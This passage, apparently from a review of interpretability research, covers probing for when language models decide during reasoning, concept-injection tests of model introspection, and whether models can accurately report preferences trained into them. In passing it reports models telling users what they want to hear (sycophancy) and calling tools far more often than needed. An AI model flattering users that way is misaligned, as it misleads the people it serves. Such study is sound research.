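Just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, their next-mention probe had an accuracy of .966 (chance was .234) and their final-answer probe had an accuracy of .221 (chance was .186). These figures come from 353 correct solutions in which the right candidate had not yet appeared at that point. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result, with accuracies of .867 and .240.

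The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it. In Qwen3.5-4B's concluding text, the probe's accuracy was .182 sixteen tokens before the answer, .393 four tokens before and .857 one token before. A researcher who tested only the last position might overestimate how well the probe reads the model's decision.

The probe could also have been too weak to detect an answer that was there. To check, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations and retrained the probe. Even a signal at a tenth of full strength raised accuracy to .317. The probe can therefore detect this kind of signal, though the model may represent its answer in another form that this test doesn't cover.

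In the setting where the order reversed, with Qwen3-8B reasoning about exam questions, the final-answer probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points, and the next-mention probe beat it by 23. The final-answer probe had a 40-point advantage even before the trace had mentioned any option letter. It was predicting the model's answer rather than the correct one. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

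Han and colleagues tested two models on both tasks to find out whether the model or the task caused the reversal. They couldn't complete the comparison because their next-mention probes didn't train reliably on the puzzle under the new procedure. They note that a probe's failure to train isn't evidence that the information is missing.

Their causal tests were also inconclusive. They first checked whether steering could change an answer at the point where the model writes it. Steering changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusions from that method. They then replaced all the activations at one layer, just before the model named a candidate, with those from just before it named a different one. The model named the new candidate 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3%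 with no replacement. This suggests that the candidate the model names next can change without changing its final answer, but the researchers had not decided in advance how small a change would count as no effect.

A probe that predicts tool calls may be detecting the next token rather than a decision, and this is a bigger problem at the end of the reasoning trace than at the start. Before the reasoning, the next token is part of the reasoning, so a probe that predicts a tool call there isn't just reading that token. At the end, the model is about to write either a command or a reply, so near-perfect accuracy is much less surprising.

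### What the request gives away

A probe that predicts a model's decision before it reasons may only be detecting features of the request. For example, some When2Call requests come with no tools. A model is unlikely to call a tool that doesn't exist, so a probe could predict the outcome from the empty tool list without detecting any decision.

The activations also hold information about whether a tool is needed, which the model doesn't always act on. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a tool as necessary for a question if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. Across four models, the model either called a tool it didn't need or didn't call one it needed on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones. Probes could often detect both whether a tool was needed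 and whether the model would call one, but in the later layers, at the last token of the prompt, the directions for the two were nearly at right angles, so a signal that a tool is needed is quite different from a signal that the model will call one.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise predicted whether six models needed a tool before the models produced any output, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96. The models still called tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

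Esakkiraja and colleagues labelled their examples by what the model did, so they avoided the cruder mistake of treating what a request needs as what the model decided. But the model's actions still overlap with what requests need, and the researchers didn't test how well a request's wording predicts the action.

Such a test usually compares the probe with a text-only baseline. The baseline is a simple classifier trained on the words and short phrases in the text, with less weight on common ones (a method called TF-IDF). *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both this classifier and always guessing the most common outcome.

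A baseline text classifier can score almost as well as probes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used both to detect sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, the classifier scored 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. Without this comparison, readers might think the probes had found something hidden, when most of what they detected was visible in the responses.

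If the text classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the model decided early. The model may still have done so, since a decision that depends on the request should be partly predictable from the request. The classifier is also easy to beat, because counting words misses much of what a reader would understand. A harder outside observer control would have a capable model read the same request and predict the action.

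### A decision that forms late

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used a text-only baseline and reached a different conclusion about when a model decides. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak, for instance to correct a mistake, or stay silent. Because a probe might learn to tell one kind of conversation from another, Mendi and Bent trained and tested their probes within groups of similar conversations.

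| Position | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | 0.631 |
| Before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| 25% to 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.976 |

The early probe barely beat the baseline, and accuracy stayed flat for at least three-quarters of the trace. When Mendi and Bent trained a version of the model to give its decision without reasoning first, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.997 against a text baseline of 0.621. Their method could therefore detect an early decision when there was one.

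The model also seems to need its reasoning for this task. With reasoning switched off, the original version chose to speak at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Tool calls may be easier to decide without reasoning, much as anachronisms were easier than logic for Cox and colleagues' models.

The late result comes from 196 examples and four positions in the reasoning, so the decision could have formed anywhere in the last quarter. The trace may also have stated the conclusion by the end. Because the baseline used only the conversation, part of the jump to 0.976 may come from text the model had just written. The main experiments used short reconstructed conversations. In tests on complete ones, Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal beyond the baseline, but the decision was still much easier to read after the reasoning.

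## Asking models when something happened inside them

Researchers can use probes and steering to study a decision without asking the model anything. They have to test separately whether the model can report when something happened. The simplest report to check is how long a task took, because researchers can time the task with an ordinary clock.

### Estimating how long a task took

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gave four models 68 tasks, such as debugging code or summarising a text. After each task, he asked the model to estimate how many seconds its response had taken. GPT-4o's estimate was 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5's was 32 seconds for tasks that took 19.

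A small open-weight model, OLMo3-7B, came close on average, with 30 seconds for tasks that took 27. But a model that said "30 seconds" every time would do equally well. Garikaparthi reports a correlation of −0.06 between OLMo's estimates and the real durations, so it apparently couldn't tell quick tasks from slow ones. (The same −0.06 also appears for estimates made before the tasks, so it may not describe the later ones.)

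GPT-5 did better when it predicted durations in advance. Its estimates were typically six times too long, but they correlated with the real times at 0.55. It may have assumed that harder tasks take longer. Garikaparthi tested this with 11 pairs of tasks in which the one labelled as harder finished sooner. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only two pairs, which is worse than guessing. None of the four models became meaningfully better at such comparisons after doing both tasks. Bryce and Bratzke suspected that people similarly judge how long they took by how hard the task felt.

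Models have little information about how long their own computation takes. Writing 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 seconds on a home graphics card, though the computation is much the same. A model has learned from its training how long tasks take people, and its prompt can include the current time, but it has no access to its own speed or to the time that has passed since it started writing.

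Unlike elapsed time, position in the text doesn't depend on the hardware. The model also still has the whole text available when it answers, along with activations it computed while processing it. Poor estimates in seconds are therefore weak evidence about whether a model could name the step at which it decided.

### Planting an event at a known place

To check reports of where an internal event occurred, a researcher needs an event whose position is known. Libet had to calibrate his clock with pulses on the skin because he couldn't produce an urge to move at a chosen moment. With a language model, a researcher can add a vector to the activations at a chosen word and then ask the model where the change occurred.

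Lindsey told several Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they noticed one. When he injected a vector for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 said that there seemed to be an injected thought, and linked it to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have worked this out. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, the production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

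However, a weakness of yes-or-no questions is that the injection might push a model towards "yes" whatever the question is. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. They measured how much an injection raised the model's score for "yes" relative to its score for "no". A strong injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19 when they asked about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

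They scored any movement towards "yes" as a detection, so if they had looked only at the first question, they could have counted 97.3% of these injections as detected. But the model started with a preference for "no" of 3.96, so on average it would still have answered "no" after an injection. Lindsey included similar control questions and found no such general shift in Claude, so the problem may be confined to smaller models. But a better test would ask a question that the model can't get right just by being pushed towards "yes".

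### Finding the altered sentence

Hahami and colleagues therefore asked the model where the injection was. They drew ten short sentences, such as "The door opens slowly", from a pool of 100 and put them in a numbered list. While the model processed the list, they added a concept vector to the activations for the words of only one sentence. They told the model in the prompt that one sentence had an injected thought, and ended the prompt just before the sentence number. They took the number with the highest score as the model's answer.

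They then repeated this with the same ten sentences, moving the injection from the first sentence to the second, and so on. The model received the same text all ten times, but the correct answer was different each time, so an outside observer who sees only the text can't do better than 10% on average. Someone who always picks the oddest sentence will be right once in ten, as will someone who always says "four". A general push towards answering "yes" doesn't help either. The design therefore controls for what an outside observer could guess, without needing a second model.

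The researchers tried ten concepts, 11 layers and seven strengths, with 50 sets of sentences for each combination. These are some of the results:

| Layer of the injection | Strength | Correct sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 88% |
| 3 | 5 | 76% |
| 4 | 8 | 65% |
| 11 to 20 | 2 to 20 | chance or below |

In a related test, the researchers injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. With strengths of 3 and 7 at layer 3, the model was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the injections were made at layer 15 or later, it did no better than chance.

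The model seems to need many layers to turn the disturbance into an answer. Hahami and colleagues examined its internal activity in a version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2. At the next layer, they could identify the altered sentence from how each attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, shifted its attention. The answer took much longer to form. Applying the logit lens to the final token gave the right sentence 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, with chance at 20%. An injection can reach later tokens only from its own layer onwards, so one made near the end of the model leaves too few layers to form the answer.

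Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, obtained a similar result with nine sentences and OLMo 3 32B, a model trained to predict text but not trained further as an assistant. The model found the altered sentence 89.6% of the time when they injected at layer 0, the first layer, and 37.7% of the time at layer 6, compared with 11.1% by chance. Their injections were four times the size of a typical activation vector. They estimate that the strength of 5 in Hahami and colleagues' best result was about twice the typical size.

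### Separate parts for whether and where

The prompt in these tests assumes that something was injected. If the question is open, the model has to report both whether anything happened and where. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that these two reports depend mainly on different parts of a model.

The researchers showed three models ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of them or changed nothing. The model had to give the label of the word where the injection happened, or answer "none" if there was no injection. By comparing runs with and without an injection, they identified two groups of attention heads, which they call gate heads and router heads. The gate heads are 32 heads in the middle layers, or 3% to 4% of each model's total. The router heads are one or two heads in a later layer.

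To test the gate heads, they took a run with an injection and replaced the outputs of those heads with their outputs from a run without one. The models then answered "none" much more often, although the injection was still there:

| Model | Correct word, with injection | Correct "none", without injection | "None" despite an injection | The same, with gate heads reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% | 38% | 82% |
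| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% | 25% | 61% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% | 24% | 81% |

In the reverse test, giving the gate heads their outputs from an injected run made the models name a word more often when nothing had been injected. In Gemma, the rate rose from 12% to 63%.

To test the router heads, Zou and colleagues took a run without any injection and replaced the outputs of both groups. The gate heads' outputs came from a run with one word altered, and the router heads' outputs came from a run with a different word altered. The models named the router heads' word in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in only 3% to 5%.

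The division isn't complete, since both groups affect how often a model reports anything. The results are also favourably selected, because the researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model and kept the 300 concepts from a large vocabulary that the model located most accurately. Performance also depended on the labels. When the researchers shuffled the digits used as labels, Llama answered "none" correctly in only 13% of trials without an injection.

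Even so, the gate heads matter for interpreting a model's denials, because a model may answer "none" while other parts of it contain information about the location. The same could be true of decisions, so a model that says it can't tell when it decided may still do better than chance if it has to name a step.

### Whether this counts as introspection

A model needs some internal information to detect an injection, because the text contains no sign of it. Singh and colleagues accept this but object to what researchers infer from it. In Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model could report correctly by detecting either one.

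They separated the two by adding trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had both passed the original test, but they often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers added an answer option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and tended to choose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity is enough to explain these models' success.

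They also set a higher standard for introspection, which requires a model to represent something *about* its own state, such as "my normal activations have been changed". A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations got too large. Its report would be accurate and would depend on the right internal fact, but the program wouldn't meet this standard. Researchers therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model is introspecting, and they need to know how it produces the report.

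Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. They follow Lindsey's definition, which requires a report to be grounded in the model's state and to be more than a direct translation of that state into words. Their gate heads are evidence against a direct translation, because resetting them mostly suppresses the report even when the router heads still carry the location.

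They also argue that the models aren't responding to just any anomaly. When they injected random directions of the same size as the concept vectors, the models found the right word in 0% to 7% of trials and reported changes no more often than when nothing had happened. When they replaced a word in the list with the concept's name instead of injecting anything, the models picked it out in at most about 11% of trials.

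The comparison with random directions is less decisive because Zou and colleagues kept the concepts that worked best but did not select the random directions in the same way. Rubin and colleagues did not filter their concepts by success and found a much smaller difference. When they injected at layer 6, their model located 42.8% of concept injections and 32.6% of random ones, both well above chance. Their model and task differed in other ways, including the lack of a "none" option, but at least one model can locate a disturbance with no particular meaning.

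### Detecting a disturbance without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) think that models detect that something unusual has happened but cannot identify what. They repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent responses at its best layer for detection, but it correctly named the concept in at most 13.9% at any layer.

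The wrong guesses support their view. If a model had partial access to the content, its mistakes should resemble the injected concept. But 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Both models tended to choose common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected.

In another experiment, the researchers placed the concept's name in the conversation before asking the question, as if the model had said it unprompted. At one layer, this raised how often Qwen named the concept correctly from 6.1% to 23.8%. The largest rise in detection at any layer was from 22.7% to 34.1%. Having the word in the text apparently helped Qwen guess the injected concept more than it helped Qwen detect the injection.

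Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, present evidence that a model can pick up some information about which concept was injected. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it, so the model had to rely on its stored activations from earlier. They also gave it a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and used the logit lens near the model's final layer to see which number it favoured. With the best of 24 prompts, it favoured the right number 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread. Overall, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17.

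Lederman and Mahowald don't think this design clearly separates recognising a concept from being more inclined to mention it. Injecting "death" leaves traces that could make the model more likely to choose anything connected with death, including its number in the list. Removing the vector before the question makes this effect less direct, but the traces remain.

A content-free signal may be enough for a timing report, because a model can say that something happened at sentence six without knowing what it was. A basis report needs the content, because "something at step nine" isn't a reason for choosing B. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, a model could be fairly good at timing reports and still invent its basis reports, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do.

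### Sham trials and a negative result

The most discouraging results come from *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which tested eight open-weight models of up to 15 billion parameters. Each trial with an altered activation had a matching sham trial with the same task and questions, but in which no activation was altered. A model that always reports a change therefore scores no better than chance.

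None of the eight models could reliably distinguish real alterations from shams. The most precise figures come from 11,216 pairs of trials on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. A real alteration received a higher detection score than its sham with probability 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. The models' activations contained the information, but without training the models had no working way to report it. Simple probes distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and made no errors on the test items at later layers. A version of Qwen trained to report such changes answered correctly in all 200 test trials, half of them shams.

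One of the eight models was Llama-3.1-8B, which found the altered sentence 88% of the time in Hahami and colleagues' location test. The two results can both be right. Hahami and colleagues also found no real detection when they asked this model yes-or-no questions. Their location test succeeded with injections in the first few layers, but accuracy had fallen to chance by layer 11. The main sham trials altered activations at layer 16, and a wider set covered layers 8 to 31. The sham study zeroed, rescaled or replaced activations, which may also be harder to report than the concept vector Hahami and colleagues added, which was about twice the size of a typical activation vector.

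The sham study also asked where the change had happened, but it asked for a *layer*, and in 967 of 1,184 trials the models said they couldn't name one. This result has little bearing on whether they could have named a sentence. The study also can't show whether an event becomes harder to report as time passes. Its design includes a delayed question, but the researcher ran a version that only hid the earlier text from the model, with no real delay.

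Pearson-Vogel and colleagues come closer to testing memory for a past event, because they removed the injection before asking the model about it. With the question alone, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier activations, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. However, an injection also raised the probability of "yes" to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, so some of the 39.9% may come from a general effect on uncertain answers.

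### Stated confidence

A model's stated confidence can carry information that its answer doesn't. In the sham study, all 190 usable answers from Qwen2.5-7B were that nothing had changed, but its average stated confidence was 0.858 when nothing had changed and 0.620 when something had. Given a random pair of one altered and one unaltered trial, choosing the one with lower confidence would identify the altered trial 64.7% of the time.

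The effect was modest, and Qwen showed it most clearly of the eight models. Qwen always answered "nothing changed", so it was right on every sham trial and wrong on every altered one. Its lower confidence on altered trials could therefore mean that it had some information about the alteration, or that the alteration made it less sure of everything. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't compare Qwen's confidence on unrelated questions.

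The same ambiguity would arise if researchers asked a model how sure it is at each step of its reasoning. A rise in confidence might show that the model had settled on an answer, or only that the problem had become easier. To tell these apart, researchers would need traces in which the model settles firmly on a wrong answer.

### How the question affects the report

Asking people about an intention, as Matsuhashi and Hallett did, might help create one. Researchers can avoid part of this problem with language models. A model processes each token using only the text before it, so a question added at the end can't change activations the model has already computed.

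An instruction given beforehand can change what happens inside a model. Lindsey asked Claude models to write a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and found the word represented in their activations. When he told them *not* to think about it, the representation was weaker but still above its usual level. Telling a model in advance to watch for the moment it decides may therefore change how and when it decides. It is safer to let the model finish before asking about the decision.

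Even a late question affects how the model uses the information it has. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried four ways of describing the injection, combined with five background texts or none. The most accurate combination was a passage of meaningless filler text followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient. Its accuracy was 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. A poetic text about attention raised the probability of "yes" to 47% without any injection, and injecting a concept lowered it. The document that helped Qwen so much reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

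Wording can also produce false reports that look like introspection. When Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into Qwen3-235B and asked whether it now felt like it had hands, it said yes in 29% of coherent responses at one of the better settings. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so they still think the model was detecting the injections at those settings. At many other layers, the model was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

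If the injection stays on while the model reads the question, it may also change how the model interprets the question. Removing the vector before the question prevents this, though its traces remain in the earlier activations.

### From a planted event to a decision

The location test is closer to a calibration for reports of internal events than anything Libet had. But the calibration applies to decisions only if models can report them about as well as they can report injections, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

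An injection is large, abrupt and confined to a few words, and it leaves a trace that is easy to find. Rubin and colleagues trained a probe to identify the altered sentence from OLMo's activations at the end of the prompt, and it was right 99.1% of the time. Early in OLMo's training, the probe was already right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. Before any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, so an injection can leave a trace of its location even in a network that has no decisions to report.

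A decision may leave no comparable trace. In the maze experiments by Okcu and colleagues, the model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. To report the commitment point correctly, a model would have to distinguish the last change from the earlier ones, which may have looked much the same when they happened, and detect that its preference stayed fixed afterwards. No single place in the activations holds that fact, because it depends on everything that came later.

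A preference between answers may also form in different layers from the ones where models can locate injections. The models in the location tests did best when the injection came in the first few layers, which left most of the network to process it. A model has to understand the question before it can prefer an answer, so the preference probably forms in later layers, where Llama-3.1-8B could no longer locate an injection.

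It is still worth checking that a model can pass the location test before asking about its decisions. A model may be able to name the sentence where a researcher altered its activations but not the step where its answer settled, just as subject 5 in the moving-dots study could time a beep but not his own decisions. In that case, the model can match an internal event to a position in the text, so its failure to locate the decision must have another cause.

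## Checking stated reasons against preferences trained into the model

Researchers who inject a vector know the position of the resulting internal event, which helps them check timing reports. To check a basis report, they need to know the reason for a choice, and one way is to train that reason into the model. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose between options according to hidden preferences, then asked the models what those preferences were.

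### Random preferences and a fresh conversation

The researchers used 100 characters, each of whom always faced the same kind of choice. For example, Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. They then multiplied each attribute's value by its weight and added up the results. The character preferred the option with the higher total.

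The researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 50 choices per character. These examples showed which option the character preferred, but never how heavily the character weighed each attribute. The models then chose between new pairs of options. In separate conversations, the models stated how heavily they had weighed each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100.

The models could not guess the preferences from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings. Asking in a fresh conversation kept the models from inferring their preferences from their earlier choices. The researchers also told the models to state the weights behind a new choice without revealing the choice, so the models had no written decision to infer them from.

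If the training only partly worked, a model might keep some of its preference for large condos, and a common-sense guess would match that remaining preference. To check for this, the researchers also asked the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, to report their weights. The reported weights had almost no correlation with the weights the trained models were using (0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o-mini).

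### Recovering the weights from choices

A model may not learn exactly the weights that researchers try to teach it, so they have to estimate the ones it uses from its choices. Plunkett and colleagues did this by logistic regression. For each attribute, let *d* be option A's value minus option B's, divided by the attribute's full range, and let *w* be the weight. Then:

log(P(A) / P(B)) = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + *w*₃*d*₃ + *w*₄*d*₄ + *w*₅*d*₅

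Suppose condo A is larger than condo B by half the range, the two are otherwise the same, and the model chooses A 18% of the time. The left side is log(0.18 / 0.82), or about −1.5, so the weight on floor area is −1.5 / 0.5 = −3. Now suppose A also has more natural light, again by half the range, and the model chooses A 62% of the time. The left side is now about 0.5. Floor area still contributes −1.5, so light must contribute 2, and its weight is 2 / 0.5 = 4. In the real data, the options differ on several attributes at once, and the regression finds the five weights that best fit all the choices.

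Here is a full set of invented weights for Macbeth, with two possible reports:

| Attribute | Recovered weight | Report by a trained model | Report from common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −3 | −60 | 80 |
| Ceiling height | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| Natural light | 4 | 50 | 70 |
| Quiet | −2 | 20 | 60 |
| Walkability | 0 | −20 | 60 |
| Correlation with recovered weights | | 0.76 | −0.24 |

The difference in scale doesn't affect the correlation, which measures only whether the two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The trained model's report has a correlation of 0.76 even though it gets one preference backwards, listing a preference for quiet when the model's choices favour noise.

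### Accuracy before and after training on reports

The real models learned the choices well. Their recovered weights correlated with the ones the researchers had tried to teach at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. These are the correlations between stated and recovered weights:

| Preferences | Training on accurate reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in | Before | 0.54 | 0.50 |
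| Trained in | After | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native | Before | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native | After | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Squaring the correlation between two sets of numbers gives the share of variation in one that the other accounts for. GPT-4o's reports therefore accounted for about 29% of the variation in its trained-in preference weights at first, and 55% after training on accurate reports.

For that training, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models the correct weights for 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two groups. The models couldn't have succeeded by memorising the weights they were shown, because the test covered different characters.

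The native preferences concerned 100 new characters the models had not been trained on, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The improvement shows that the training had taught the models more than to recite the preferences researchers had installed. But the weights behind the native preferences weren't random. They probably came from common sense, so another model might guess them just as well. The training may simply have taught the models to make better guesses or use the scale more consistently.

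Evidence from other tasks makes this a serious possibility. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with how they behaved in a range of tests. A model's predictions matched its own behaviour only slightly better than they matched other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). The average of other models' predictions about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did.

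*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) studied preferences that researchers had not trained into the models, using newer models including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B. The models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software and named the attribute that had mattered most. A regression fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones, but the attribute it identified as most important matched the model's answer only 61% of the time. When the same models scored the attributes in a fresh conversation without making the choice, their top-scoring attribute also matched the regression's 61% of the time. Having made the choice apparently didn't help the models explain it overall.

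In some of these mismatches, two attributes were nearly tied. In others, the regression may have been wrong, so Freedman and Toni checked 314 mismatches by removing one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute the regression had identified changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. The recovered weights are therefore an imperfect guide to the real reason, but a better one than the model's stated reason.

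### Models that learn the choices but not the report

A model can learn a preference without being able to state it. In 2026, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the experiment with five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*). They trained the models only on choices, not on reports. All five learned the choices well, with correlations of about 0.9 between the intended and recovered preference weights, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models became negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers can't fully explain.

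Before any training, all but the smallest model did better than chance at reporting what drove their choices. The researchers think common sense guided both the models' choices and their reports. The same concern applies to the native preferences in the GPT-4o study. Training on random weights changed the choices, and the reports no longer matched them.

The researchers then adjusted the training settings for the 32-billion-parameter model and compared two checkpoints, which are saved copies from different stages of training:

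| Checkpoint | Recovered against intended weights | Stated against recovered weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The choices improved only modestly between the checkpoints, while the reports went from mostly uninformative to fairly accurate. The early checkpoint resembles subject 5 in the moving-dots study, who made decisions normally but couldn't report when he had made them.

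The delay may depend on whether the model reasons before answering. These models had to give their weights immediately. When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model reason first, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training. It may have worked out its preferences by considering possible choices, but nobody tested this. In Google's Gemma 4 family, also, only the larger of two models gave accurate reports, and only in some training runs. Those reports didn't lag behind the model's choices.

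### Whether choosing and reporting share machinery

Atkinson and colleagues used the two checkpoints to study what changes inside a model when its reports become accurate. They had trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to each layer, and left the original weights fixed. Switching off the adapter in a layer undoes the training there.

The researchers removed the adapter from more and more layers, starting from either end of the model, and measured the model's choices and reports each time. The effects appeared five or six layers earlier in the accurate checkpoint than in the inaccurate one. This suggests that the preferences had moved to earlier layers during training.

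A second experiment tested whether it matters which layers are trained. Qwen3-14B had failed to report its preferences accurately when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports became much more accurate. Training only later layers never had this effect, so the improvement didn't come just from training fewer weights.

The researchers suspect that the model already has a mechanism for putting stored information into words, and that this mechanism can use a preference only if the preference is available early enough. A preference stored later can still affect the choice between A and B, but it comes too late to affect what the model reports.

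These layer experiments show where the preferences are, but choosing and reporting could still use different weights within the same layers. To check, the researchers trained 32 pairs of small adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character, one on top of the inaccurate checkpoint and the other on the accurate one. The researchers then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting.

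The two tasks, choosing and reporting, had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means that the same parts of the model matter in the same proportions. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

They then intervened by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence that choosing and reporting share more machinery in the accurate models.

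However, all 32 pairs were built on the same two checkpoints, so they are not fully independent. Across 100 characters within the inaccurate checkpoint, similarity and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.20. The scores of accurate and inaccurate models also overlapped, so the method can't confirm that any one model's reports are accurate.

### Knowing a preference without observing a decision

An accurate report doesn't show that a model observed itself deciding. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes how training can make a report accurate without grounding it in the state it describes. For example, training on Macbeth's choices might teach a model to choose small condos and, separately, teach it that Macbeth likes small condos. If something later changed how the model chose, the model could still report the old preference. Morris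 and Plunkett say the GPT-4o experiment, which they helped run, has this problem.

The shared machinery in Qwen3 is evidence that the model didn't learn to choose and to describe how it would choose entirely separately. But it may have stored a preference that it can use for both, just as a person who hates noise can say so before looking at any flats. That is real self-knowledge, but it concerns a lasting preference, while a basis report is about what happened in one decision.

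Neither experiment was designed to detect this difference. Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports for each character, and Atkinson and colleagues averaged 24, which would mostly remove anything specific to one decision. The models also never stated the choices they were describing, and it is unclear whether they made those choices internally.

A better test would use decisions in which the usual preference wasn't the reason. If Macbeth cares most about light but two condos are equally bright, light can't explain his choice between them. Freedman and Toni's method accounts for this because it multiplies each weight by the difference between the options. But a model could still pass by combining its general preferences with the differences stated in the prompt. To rule this out, the reason would have to depend on something that can't be inferred from the prompt and the model's usual preferences.

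### How well people report their own weights

People do well on a similar test. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between rental homes or between films, then state how much weight they gave each of nine attributes. The average correlation between a person's stated weights and those recovered from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

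About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, so they could get a near-perfect score just by naming it. The averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. The researchers also allowed for people who used shortcuts, such as considering only their most important attribute. Only 40% of participants weighed and added up all the attributes, so earlier studies that assumed everyone did probably misjudged how accurate people were.

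Unlike the models, these people had just made the choices and could have inferred their weights from those choices. As a control, Morris and colleagues therefore showed outside observers all of someone's choices and paid them a bonus for judging that person's weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower than those of the people who made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

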